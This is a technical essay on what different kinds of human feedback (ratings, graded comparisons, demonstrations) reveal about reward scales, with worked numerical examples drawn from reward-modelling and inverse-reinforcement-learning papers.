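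An ordered logit wouldn't solve the problem for error-free ratings either. It would place D between the third and fourth cut-points, but the data wouldn't determine where those cut-points are. Broad categories also hide differences between answers. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

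### The dispute over Likert data

Psychologists have argued for decades about treating ordered responses as equally spaced numbers. Their questionnaires use Likert items, which ask people to choose from ordered responses such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers routinely number the responses and average them. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as if they were equally spaced.

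Liddell and Kruschke showed that analyzing ordinal ratings as if they were evenly spaced can produce false alarms, where a test detects an effect that doesn't exist, as well as missed effects. It can even produce inversions, where the averages come out in the opposite order to the true means. Averaging several items did not help. They recommend ordered-probit models instead. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example of an inversion from real film ratings, in which a t-test put one film 0.14 ahead of another and an ordered probit put it 0.2 behind. The author admits to cherry-picking the pair.

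An inversion can occur only when the two distributions have different shapes. Schnuerch and colleagues imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad. Forty of the Marines answer "never" and 30 answer "always", while the students cluster at "often". With codes from 1 to 5, the Marines average 2.75 and the students 3.62. If "always" were coded as 20 instead of 5, the Marines would average 7.25 and the students 6.62. No increasing code could reverse the order if one group were at least as likely as the other to exceed every category boundary, a condition called stochastic dominance. Neither the gamble on A or D nor the sure C dominates the other in this sense, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which is better.

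Even when one group's recorded ratings dominate another's, we don't know where people stand within each category. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) asked when answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" determine which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that, without assumptions about the shape of the underlying distribution, the necessary conditions are so strong that real data will probably never meet them.

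Defenders of averaging have replied with evidence about how people use such scales. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades and found that reported feelings predicted later actions nearly linearly. If the steps on the scale had very different sizes, one would expect a curve, unless the link between feelings and actions curved the opposite way. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) answered Bond and Lang more directly. They showed that recoding can reverse a result only if the factor being studied has different effects at different levels of happiness, and derived a test for when that is possible.

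The practice is also safer in the middle of a scale. *Under my umbrella*, a 2025 study of rating scales, compared ordinal and linear estimates for several sets of replicated experiments. In one set with averages near the centre of the scale, the two methods found about the same amount of variation between replications.

These defences apply less well to reward models. A survey researcher usually wants to know the direction of an effect, which mildly uneven spacing rarely changes. But training depends on how a likely small loss compares with an unlikely large gain, as in the gamble, and it keeps pushing outputs towards the top of the rating scale, where ratings distinguish least. With the same cut-points and noise as before, answers with rewards of 8 and 12 would have average ratings of 4.87 and 5.00, while the average ratings of B and D, whose rewards also differ by 4, are almost 2 points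 apart.

### Strict raters and shifting ranges

The discussion so far has assumed that all raters share one set of cut-points. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two requirements for using ratings as quantities, either of which can be met without the other. One-point steps must represent equal changes, and each number must mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

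If the second condition fails, the ratings can even put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose a lenient rater with cut-points 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 rates C, while a strict rater with cut-points 2.5, 5.5, 7 and 9 rates D. C gets a 3 and D gets a 2, although D is better. Assigning answers to raters at random would turn such differences into extra noise, but if the strict rater specialises in medical questions, medical answers will look worse than they are.

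Developers can give each rater j separate cut-points ψⱼₖ. They can estimate these only if raters rate some of the same answers or are assigned answers at random, because otherwise they can't distinguish a strict rater from one who was given worse answers. A comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both answers, so their strictness cancels out.

One person's cut-points can also move over time. Someone who has seen only A, B and C may spread them across the whole scale and give C a 5, then give C a 3 once answers like D start to appear. Psychologists call this a range effect. It matters for reward models because the answers change as the language model improves. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes graded comparisons collected at Meta in 14 weekly batches. The share labelled "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose steeply over time, which the paper attributes to better models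 whose answers were harder to tell apart. If annotators had also begun to use stronger words for smaller differences, the real gaps would have narrowed even more than the labels show.

### Judgments that might fix a ratio or a zero

One way to avoid arbitrary categories is to ask raters for numbers in proportion to quality. Stevens, who drew up the classification of scales, later championed this method, called magnitude estimation, for sensations such as loudness. A researcher might tell a rater that answer C counts as 10 and ask for a number for D. A rater who judged ratios perfectly would say 25, because D's reward is 2.5 times C's. Stevens held that such numbers form a ratio scale.

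The argument assumes that when raters call one answer twice as good as another, its reward is twice as large. A rater who reports the square root of each ratio would give D about 16, and would be just as consistent. One can partly test the assumption by asking a rater to find an answer twice as good as C, then one three times as good as that, and checking whether the second matches an answer chosen as six times as good as C. A rater who fails is not using "twice" and "three times" as multipliers. But the square-root rater would pass, since √2 × √3 = √6, so even perfect consistency establishes ratios only up to an unknown power. The method also assumes that reward has a natural zero, and it breaks down for answers whose reward is below zero.

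A thumbs-up button is a rating with two categories and one cut-point ψ, and the chance of a thumbs-up is F(r − ψ). Enough clicks therefore reveal how far each answer's reward r lies above or below ψ. But ψ is the point where the rater stops being satisfied, so a zero placed there moves with the rater's expectations. Suppose C has a reward of 2 and D has a reward of 5. Measured from a cut-point of 1.5, D is seven times as good as C, but measured from a cut-point of 0, it is 2.5 times as good.

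A stop signal can do better because it refers to a definite alternative. When the owner of a household robot presses stop, they prefer halting the robot to letting it continue. If we define the reward of halting as zero, the press is evidence that the expected return from continuing is negative. This inference assumes that the owner is watching and that pressing stop takes no effort. If the owner tolerates an expected return as low as −0.5 before crossing the room to press stop, the threshold for pressing is −0.5 instead of zero.

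Developers often need such a level. Touvron and colleagues train separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and use the safety score in place of the helpfulness score when the safety score is below 0.15. Comparisons couldn't have shown what a safety score of 0.15 means. The researchers chose the cut-off by checking scores against labelled test answers. Of the answers below it, 89% were unsafe, and these made up 55% of all unsafe answers. Training the safety model on safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons raised the share of unsafe answers caught at a cut-off of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

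### Graded comparisons

The ordered logit can model graded comparisons if we replace r with the reward difference Δ between the two answers, so that the cut-points divide differences instead of levels. Suppose an error-free annotator calls a difference below 1.5 "slightly better", one between 1.5 and 3.5 "better", and anything larger "much better". This annotator would call B slightly better than A, C slightly better than B, and D better than C.

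These labels give more information than error-free binary choices could. They show that the gap from C to D is larger than the gap from B to C, so a language model that gives B or D with equal chances is better than one that always gives C. Suppes and Zinnes describe this kind of scale, between ordinal and interval, in which gaps can be ranked but not measured. The labels don't settle the gamble on A or D, because the gaps from A to C (2) and from C to D (3) both count as "better".

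Developers usually give the words numbers by hand. Touvron and colleagues subtract a margin m from the reward difference in the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where σ is the logistic function. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", and a second set a third of that size.

In an ordered logit, σ(Δ − m) is the probability of a label at least as strong as the one whose lower cut-point is m. Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore assume that the boundaries between labels lie at 1, 2 and 3 units of noise. The loss omits each label's upper boundary, so a gap of 10 on a pair labelled "slightly better" is barely penalised, even though the annotator chose not to call it "better".

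In Meta's tests, the margins made little difference to accuracy. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, the reward model picked the preferred answer 62.5% of the time without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. With the large margins, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs labelled "significantly better" but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs. The margins affected the scores more, splitting them into a high group and a low group. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

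Wang and colleagues move the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as copying each "much better" pair three times into the dataset. The weights imply no minimum gap. If all the labels for some type of pair have the same strength, the weight cancels out and the fitted gap depends only on the win rate.

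The two losses differ most when annotators disagree. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred X to Y by 1 and 40% preferred Y to X by 5. Ordinary comparisons put X ahead by 0.41, although Y had the higher average reward. Suppose the first group now says "slightly better" and the second says "much better". The weighted loss counts each "much better" three times, so Y gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 votes to X's 0.6 and is ahead by ln 2, or 0.69. The margin loss with margins of 1 and 3 still puts X ahead by 0.40, because no margin can give a label more influence on the rewards than one full vote. Y wins under the weighted loss only if "much better" counts more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better", and the developers chose the weight of 3.

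Researchers can also convert labels to numbers before training begins. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators for each label, coded the six options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, averaged the three most similar codes, and rounded the result to a whole number. Two votes for "slightly better" and one for "much better" become "better", a label that nobody chose. When two annotators slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues left samples that rounded to 0, which were 22% of the total, out of training. They also excluded a seventh option, "neither response is valid", which was the only option for judging the answers against an absolute standard.

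### Labels as shares of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the words a different meaning. They report that Meta's team for Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. To save this information, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the first answer. A label then becomes a number Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and the loss is

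−Z × log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−Δ).

Unlike the margin and weighted losses, this one has a definite target gap for each label. It reaches its minimum when σ(Δ) = Z, so the target gap for "slightly better" is ln 3, or about 1.10.

They assume only that labels are right on average, meaning that for any pair, the mean of Z equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit noise in a limited sample, but that the loss averaged over unlimited data is the same whether labels have two levels or five. Finer labels therefore save annotators effort but add no information about distance beyond what binary choices provide.

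The assumption also means that annotators who follow the guideline report how many people would agree, not how strongly they feel, so an answer that nearly everyone prefers because of a single comma would count as "better". The assumption fails if annotators ignore the guideline and report strength of feeling instead.

The experiments couldn't test this assumption, because the labels were generated to satisfy it exactly. Liu, Pan and colleagues took a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs and used a strong existing reward model to compute a preference probability for each. They then used these probabilities to sample labels with two, three or five levels. With levels at 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, a pair with probability 0.7 would get 0.8 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 otherwise. They trained two small language models as reward models, with five runs for each setting.

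| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs from other sources, a third level adds more than three points. Most of the benefit comes from being able to record a tie.

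A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy until all the pairs were ties, when accuracy fell to chance or below. But they had a large effect on the size of the gaps between rewards. The Gemma model's average loss against the exact probabilities was 6.48 with no ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. With only binary labels, the gaps had grown far too large, and adding pairs labelled as equal limited that growth.

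### Learning the cut-points from data

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit the cut-points along with the rewards instead of choosing them. Their main version is the ordered logit on reward differences, constrained so that "slightly better" covers the same range of differences whichever answer comes first. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets of seven-level human labels, and compared their methods with the margin loss, the weighted loss and fixed probabilities for each label.

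The symmetric ordered logit had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its best result was 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the margin loss with the same model and data. Its smallest lead was 0.2 points, and the weighted loss had the best average in two combinations. Each setting had only one training run, so the small leads are weak evidence that it is better. Dropping the symmetry constraint lowered the average in 10 of the 12 combinations.

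Predicting the strength of a preference is a more direct test of distances. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordered logit predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For the other methods, Afsharrad and colleagues froze the trained rewards and fitted cut-points afterwards. The best of these methods scored 16.1% and 48.7%. Evidently, their reward differences didn't match the labels closely enough for any set of cut-points to separate them well. On the newer HelpSteer3, the ordered logit scored about 55% and 85%.

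Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training labels. Moving every label one level up or down at random left the RewardBench average almost unchanged, at 84.6%, while replacing half of the labels with random ones reduced it to 75.7%. They call the first kind of corruption systematic and say the learned cut-points compensated for it. But errors that go up as often as down tend to average out, and the experiment included no consistently strict rater, so it doesn't show whether one shared set of cut-points can handle real differences between raters.

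If the model can sort every training pair into its correct category, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large cut-points. The size of the penalty then helps determine the unit of reward, which would otherwise come from the annotators' noise.

On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordered logit ranked 282 wrongly. In those pairs, the worse answer's lead averaged 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for the ordered logit, which the paper reports as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. That percentage depends on the unit of reward, because halving all of a model's rewards halves the average lead without changing any ranking or the number of errors. Some of the reduction may come from more accurate scoring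 of hard pairs, and some may come from the penalty shrinking every gap between rewards. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap would help to separate the two effects.

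## Demonstrations: reward differences mixed with the demonstrator's skill

People who compare or rate answers state a judgment, but a demonstrator only acts, so the developer has to infer a reward that would explain the behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning usually goes from reward to behaviour.

Brown and Niekum (2018) note in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from demonstrations lets a system work out what to do in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where copying them directly gives little guidance. How much of the reward the developer can recover depends on how well the demonstrator performs.

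### What a perfect demonstrator reveals

For the prompt with four possible answers, A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, a perfect demonstrator always writes D. The developer learns only that D is at least as good as each of the others. Rewards of 4, 3, 0 and 5 would explain the demonstrations equally well. So would four zeros, because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Perfect demonstrations therefore establish even less than an ordinal scale, since they identify the best answer but leave the others unordered.

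Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised the set of all rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. The set has a simple shape if the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s. If the demonstrator takes a when b was also possible, then

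w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

One such inequality limits the weights to half of the space of possible weights, and each further choice can rule out more of that space. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same half-spaces for the reverse problem of modeling what people infer when they watch a robot.

Suppose a household robot's owner walks around a rug to reach the door, crossing three bare tiles instead of one rug tile. If we ignore discounting, three bare tiles must be at least as good as one rug tile. In another room, the way around is five bare tiles long, and the owner crosses the one rug tile instead. If a bare tile's reward is −1, a rug tile's reward must be between −5 and −3. More rooms could narrow this range further, so a series of inequalities can determine the rate of exchange between features quite precisely. But the unit remains arbitrary,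 because rewards of −10 for a bare tile and −40 for a rug tile explain the owner's routes as well as −1 and −4 do.

Ng and Russell add a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. One option is to prefer rewards that maximise the gap between the demonstrated behaviour and the next-best alternative. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this gives D a reward of 1 and the other three answers 0. The gap of 1 comes from the criterion and the permitted range, and would be the same if D were only slightly better than C.

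### How comparisons narrow the reward further

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited error-free comparisons rule out more possible rewards than unlimited perfect demonstrations. They studied machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the reward picks the feedback that conveys it best.

The first half of the proof replaces each perfect demonstration with comparisons showing that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Any reward that fits all the comparisons must therefore fit all the demonstrations. The second half uses comparisons between behaviours that a perfect demonstrator would never show. In the running example, these comparisons establish that C is better than B and B is better than A, which rules out rewards such as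 4, 3, 0 and 5.

This second half holds only if the demonstrations don't already imply the missing comparisons, a condition Larian and colleagues state in their appendix. Suppose the only thing that matters is how many cups the robot puts away, and the owner demonstrates putting away three when fewer were possible. Then the weight on cups can't be negative, so three cups are at least as good as two, and two at least as good as one. Comparing two cups with one would only rule out a weight of exactly zero.

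Larian and colleagues prove that, under the same kind of condition, comparisons also narrow down the reward more than corrections or emergency stops do. A correction is a person's improvement on something the robot did, and an emergency stop compares a behaviour only with halting partway through it. Part of the advantage comes from comparing behaviours with different starting points, so that part is missing when annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

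Demonstrations do better than comparisons when there is little feedback. In a small grid world with two features, five demonstrations left a smaller set of possible weights than five comparisons. A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, and it took about 15 to 20 comparisons to come close. This is because a demonstration contrasts the chosen action with every alternative at every step, while a comparison adds one inequality.

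### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and as with comparisons, the mistakes carry information about distance. The usual response model makes the chance of showing a behaviour proportional to exp(β × value). For a single answer the value is simply its reward, so

P(i) = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the answers the demonstrator could have given. Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, because the formula has the same form as one in Ludwig Boltzmann's physics. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum, which gives

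rᵢ − rⱼ = (1/β) ln(P(i) / P(j)).

The inverse temperature β now describes the demonstrator's skill.

| Answer | True reward | How often a demonstrator with β = 1 shows it | How often a demonstrator with β = 2 shows it | Reward inferred from the second demonstrator if the developer assumes β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6% | 0.005% | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4.6% | 0.25% | 4 |
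| D | 5 | 93.0% | 99.7% | 10 |

A developer who knows that β is 1 can recover all the gaps from the first demonstrator's percentages. For example, D appears about 20 times as often as C, so the gap between them is about ln 20, or 3. Noisy demonstrations therefore give the same type of scale as noisy comparisons, with the demonstrator's noise as the unit. The advantage that Larian and colleagues proved for error-free comparisons disappears in this example, because unlimited noisy demonstrations also determine the order of A, B and C.

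They do so slowly, and more slowly the better the demonstrator is. In 1,000 demonstrations, we would expect the first person to write C about 46 times, B 17 times and A 6 times. The second person would write C two or three times and probably never write A or B. We would expect this person to write A only about once in every 22,000 demonstrations.

A method that assumes a perfect demonstrator fails in a different way on noisy data. Brown and Niekum point out that if a demonstrator shows two different actions in the same state and both are optimal, each must be at least as good as the other, so their values must be equal. The first demonstrator eventually writes all four answers, so a method that treats each one as optimal would assign all four the same reward.

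### Skill mistaken for the size of the reward

The last column of the table gives the rewards a developer would infer by interpreting the better demonstrator's behavior as if β were 1. Every gap doubles, so D appears to be 6 better than C instead of 3, because the developer has mistaken the demonstrator's greater skill for larger reward differences. As with comparisons, no amount of data can reveal the error, because β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product.

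If all the demonstrations come from one person with constant skill, the ratios between the gaps are still correct. Pooling demonstrations from people with different skills can distort the ratios too. If half the demonstrations come from the first person and half from the second, the combined percentages imply rewards of 0, 1.01, 2.04 and 5.72, so the gap from C to D is about 3.6 times the gap from B to C, instead of 3 times. This happens because nearly all the demonstrations of A and B come from the less skilled person, so that person's noise sets the unit at the bottom of the scale, while both people affect the gap at the top.

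Skill also depends on the equipment. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to operate. If an awkward joystick reduces an owner's β from 1 to 0.5, the inferred gaps shrink by half, although the owner still wants the same things. The same owner might have no trouble choosing the better of two recorded movements. Bıyık therefore uses one β for demonstrations and another for comparisons. The developer sets both values, and if their ratio is wrong, the two kinds of feedback will imply different gaps between the same behaviours.

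### Choices over many steps

When a task has several steps, a sensible demonstrator considers what each action leads to. Larian and colleagues therefore make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards.

Suppose the robot's owner can pick up a single cup, which earns 1 immediately and nothing later, or fetch a tray, which earns 0 now but lets them clear the table for a reward of 3 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the tray has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, against 1 for the cup. An owner with β = 1 fetches the tray 84.6% of the time. A developer who treated this as evidence about immediate reward would conclude that fetching the tray earns 1.7 more immediately than picking up the cup, when it earns 1 less. A robot trained on that reward might keep fetching trays and never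 clear the table.

To separate reward from long-run value, the developer needs to know what each action leads to and how heavily the owner discounts the future. A later reward of 5.4 with a discount factor of 0.5 also gives a value of 2.7, so it leads to the same choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for noisy demonstrators of this kind.

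### What else the demonstrator could have done

A demonstration doesn't show what the person rejected, so the developer has to assume a set of alternatives. A wrong assumption changes the inferred reward.

Suppose the demonstrator doesn't know enough to write D and chooses among A, B and C with β = 1. C then appears 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and A 9.0%. If the developer assumes that D was also available, its absence looks like a rejection. D's inferred reward falls without limit as the developer collects more demonstrations, so the best answer gets the worst score. The inferred gaps between A, B and C are still correct, because the ratio of two answers' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. But a reward model that scores answers by their features would spread the error to other answers. If D is longer than the others and, unlike them, cites sources, the model would learn to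 penalise length and citations everywhere.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a similar case in a supermarket. A shopper notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger bag, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

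Tests of the effect used small simulated grids, where a path could cross lava and end at a goal. In one test, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the human had also considered a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. Planning with the reward it inferred earned 0.666 less true return than planning with the reward it would have inferred from the paths the human actually considered.

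In other tests, Freedman and colleagues generated the sets at random. The typical loss was zero, because the robot often ended up with the same plan anyway. The average loss was largest, at 2.06, when the best path was only in the robot's set and each set contained paths that the other lacked. The human's demonstration can then be the worst path in the robot's set. In one such case, every other path in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the human wanted long paths and lava, when the opposite was true. When the robot's set contained all of the human's paths plus others, the average loss was only 0.23. The robot's set then also included the worse paths that the human had rejected.

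Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set when in doubt. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The developer in the example with D assumed a larger set than the demonstrator had, and still ranked the best answer last.

Even with a complete list of options, the inferred rewards can be wrong if the developer divides up the options differently from the demonstrator. Suppose an owner likes storing cups in the cupboard and on the shelf equally, and does each half the time. The developer lists ten slightly different arm movements that end at the cupboard and one that ends at the shelf. If all eleven had equal rewards, the formula would predict the cupboard 91% of the time. Fitting the even split requires giving the shelf movement a reward that is ln 10, or about 2.30, higher than each cupboard movement's when β is 1.

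Bıyık simplifies the formula by leaving out the sum over alternatives, so a reward counts as more probable the higher it scores the demonstration. The simplification is exact only if the sum is the same for every candidate reward. Suppose everything the robot could do takes 10 minutes, and the owner demonstrates putting away three cups, the most possible. If the squares of the weights on minutes and cups must add up to 1, the simplified formula gives the highest probability to weights of 0.96 on minutes and 0.29 on cups. Including the sum would cancel out the minutes, because every alternative takes equally long. Bıyık uses the simplified formula only for a starting estimate, which comparisons then refine.

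### Treating a demonstration as better than random behaviour

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours is hard in practice when there are very many of them and the reward is not a simple weighted sum. For example, nobody can list every answer a person might have written to a prompt. A common shortcut is to pair each demonstration with a sample of other behaviour and train the reward model as if a person had preferred the demonstration. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, do this with random behaviour and the Bradley-Terry loss.

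It is possible to work out what scale this produces. Let pᵢ be the share of demonstrations that show answer i, and qᵢ its share of the random behaviour. Among the pairs that contain i and j, the number in which i is the demonstration is proportional to pᵢqⱼ, and the number in which j is the demonstration is proportional to pⱼqᵢ. The logarithm of their ratio is the difference in reward, so with unlimited data

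rᵢ − rⱼ = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) − ln(qᵢ / qⱼ).

If the random behaviour includes all four answers equally often, the second term is zero. The first term is the true difference multiplied by the demonstrator's β, so for a noisy demonstrator the shortcut preserves all the information about distance. The random behaviour in effect replaces the assumed set of alternatives. Any other mixture changes the result, as the next table shows for the demonstrator with β = 1.

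| Behaviour paired with the demonstrations | Shares of A, B, C, D | Inferred rewards, with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0, 1, 2, 5 |
| A weak language model | 70%, 20%, 9%, 1% | 0, 2.25, 4.05, 9.25 |
| A good language model | 1%, 4%, 15%, 80% | 0, −0.39, −0.71, 0.62 |
| A model that matches the demonstrator | 0.6%, 1.7%, 4.6%, 93.0% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The weak model stretches the scale because it rarely writes the answers that the demonstrator favours. With the good model, C's inferred reward falls below A's, although C's true reward is higher. The good model writes C about three times as often as the demonstrator does, so an answer of C suggests that the demonstrator did not write it. The inferred reward measures how the demonstrator differs from the other source, which matches the true reward only if that source produces all the answers equally often.

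This matters for methods that pair demonstrations with the system's own behaviour. Brown and colleagues treat good demonstrations as better than anything the system does, now or later in training. If the pairs used only the system's latest behaviour, the inferred reward gaps would shrink towards zero as it learned to match the demonstrator. Keeping samples from earlier in training would slow this.

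With a perfect demonstrator, even uniformly random pairs give little information about the scale of the rewards. D beats A, B and C every time, so the loss keeps falling as D's reward rises, and no pair shows how the other three rank against each other. Brown and colleagues prove that a low loss guarantees minimum gaps between the demonstrations and the behaviour ranked below them. For a single pair, a loss of at most 0.1 means a gap of at least 2.25. As with error-free comparisons, the loss sets no maximum, so the final gap depends partly on settings such as the penalty that Brown and colleagues add to make the reward change smoothly along a trajectory.

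Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated tasks such as walking and driving, using demonstrations from highly trained agents. Pairing the demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than pairing them with other imperfect behaviour. On the walking and running tasks, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated less with the true rewards than those learned from ratings or comparisons. Yet in Humanoid, which has a simulated human figure, agents trained on rewards with a low correlation performed nearly as well as the expert. Evidently, a reward that separates skilled walking from random movement can be enough to teach an agent to walk, even if it poorly measures how much better one competent walk is than another.

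## What unlimited data of each kind determines, and what each use of a reward requires

As the Humanoid result illustrates, how good a reward has to be depends on what the developer uses it for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compare what feedback determines about a reward with what a particular use of that reward requires.

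Even with unlimited feedback of one kind, a developer cannot distinguish between two rewards that would produce exactly the same feedback. The possible rewards therefore fall into groups, each containing the rewards that would produce the same feedback. Each use of the reward also groups them, according to the result they lead to. A kind of feedback is sufficient for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same feedback also lead to the same result.

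The four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Error-free comparisons are enough to pick the best of several drafts, because any rewards in the right order lead to the same choice. They are not enough to choose between a model that always gives C and one that gives B or D with equal probability, because that choice depends on how far apart the rewards are. This reasoning applies Suppes and Zinnes's test for meaningful statements to decisions.

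Skalse and colleagues show that anything a developer computes from feedback is at least as ambiguous as the feedback. So if the comparisons don't determine distances, no reward model trained on them alone will recover those distances.

### Potential shaping

In a task with several steps, the reward for each step can change a great deal without affecting any decision. The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the potential be 0 in any state that ends the task. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

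new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential adds γΦ(s′) to the robot's reward when it enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. The return discounts the subtraction by one more factor of γ, so the two terms cancel. Only the subtraction for the starting state remains, which lowers the return of every trajectory from that state by the same amount.

The robot's owner can either pick up one cup for a reward of 1, or fetch a tray for 0 and then clear the table for 3. The task ends once the owner has picked up the cup or cleared the table, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table below shows the true rewards and three shaped versions.

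| | True reward | Tray potential 2 | Tray potential −2 | Start potential 2.7, tray potential 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up one cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 |
| Fetch the tray | 0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Clear the table | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Return from fetching and clearing | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

The rewards for fetching the tray range from −1.8 to 1.8, but in every column the tray's return is 1.7 higher than the cup's. An owner with β = 1 would fetch the tray 84.6% of the time under all four rewards, so demonstrations can't show which one is true.

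In the last column, each potential is the best return available from that state. The reward for an action then shows how far the action falls short of the best one. This reward is called the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that reward models often learn something close to this function, because people judge a clip more by the quality of its decisions than by the reward collected in it. Training on the exact optimal advantage leads to the same best behaviour as training on the true reward.

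### What each kind of feedback determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward each kind of feedback leaves undetected. In the table below, a fragment is any part of a trajectory, and a lottery gives one of several trajectories with stated probabilities. The last column translates their results into scale types. An absolute scale, such as a count of cups, leaves nothing free to change. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never happen or that the robot can never reach, since these are generally free to change.

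| Unlimited feedback of this kind | Undetectable changes to the rewards | Scale type |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations that include every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Weaker than ordinal: best or not best |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping; moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action | Difference scale for the long-run values of actions, with a separate zero in each state |
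| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 at every start | Absolute scale for returns |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at every start | Difference scale for returns |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None | Absolute scale for step rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least rescaling, and potential shaping with equal potentials at every start | Interval scale for returns at best |
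| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Depends on the task: from rescaling alone to any change that preserves order and zero | From a ratio scale down to an ordinal scale with a fixed zero |
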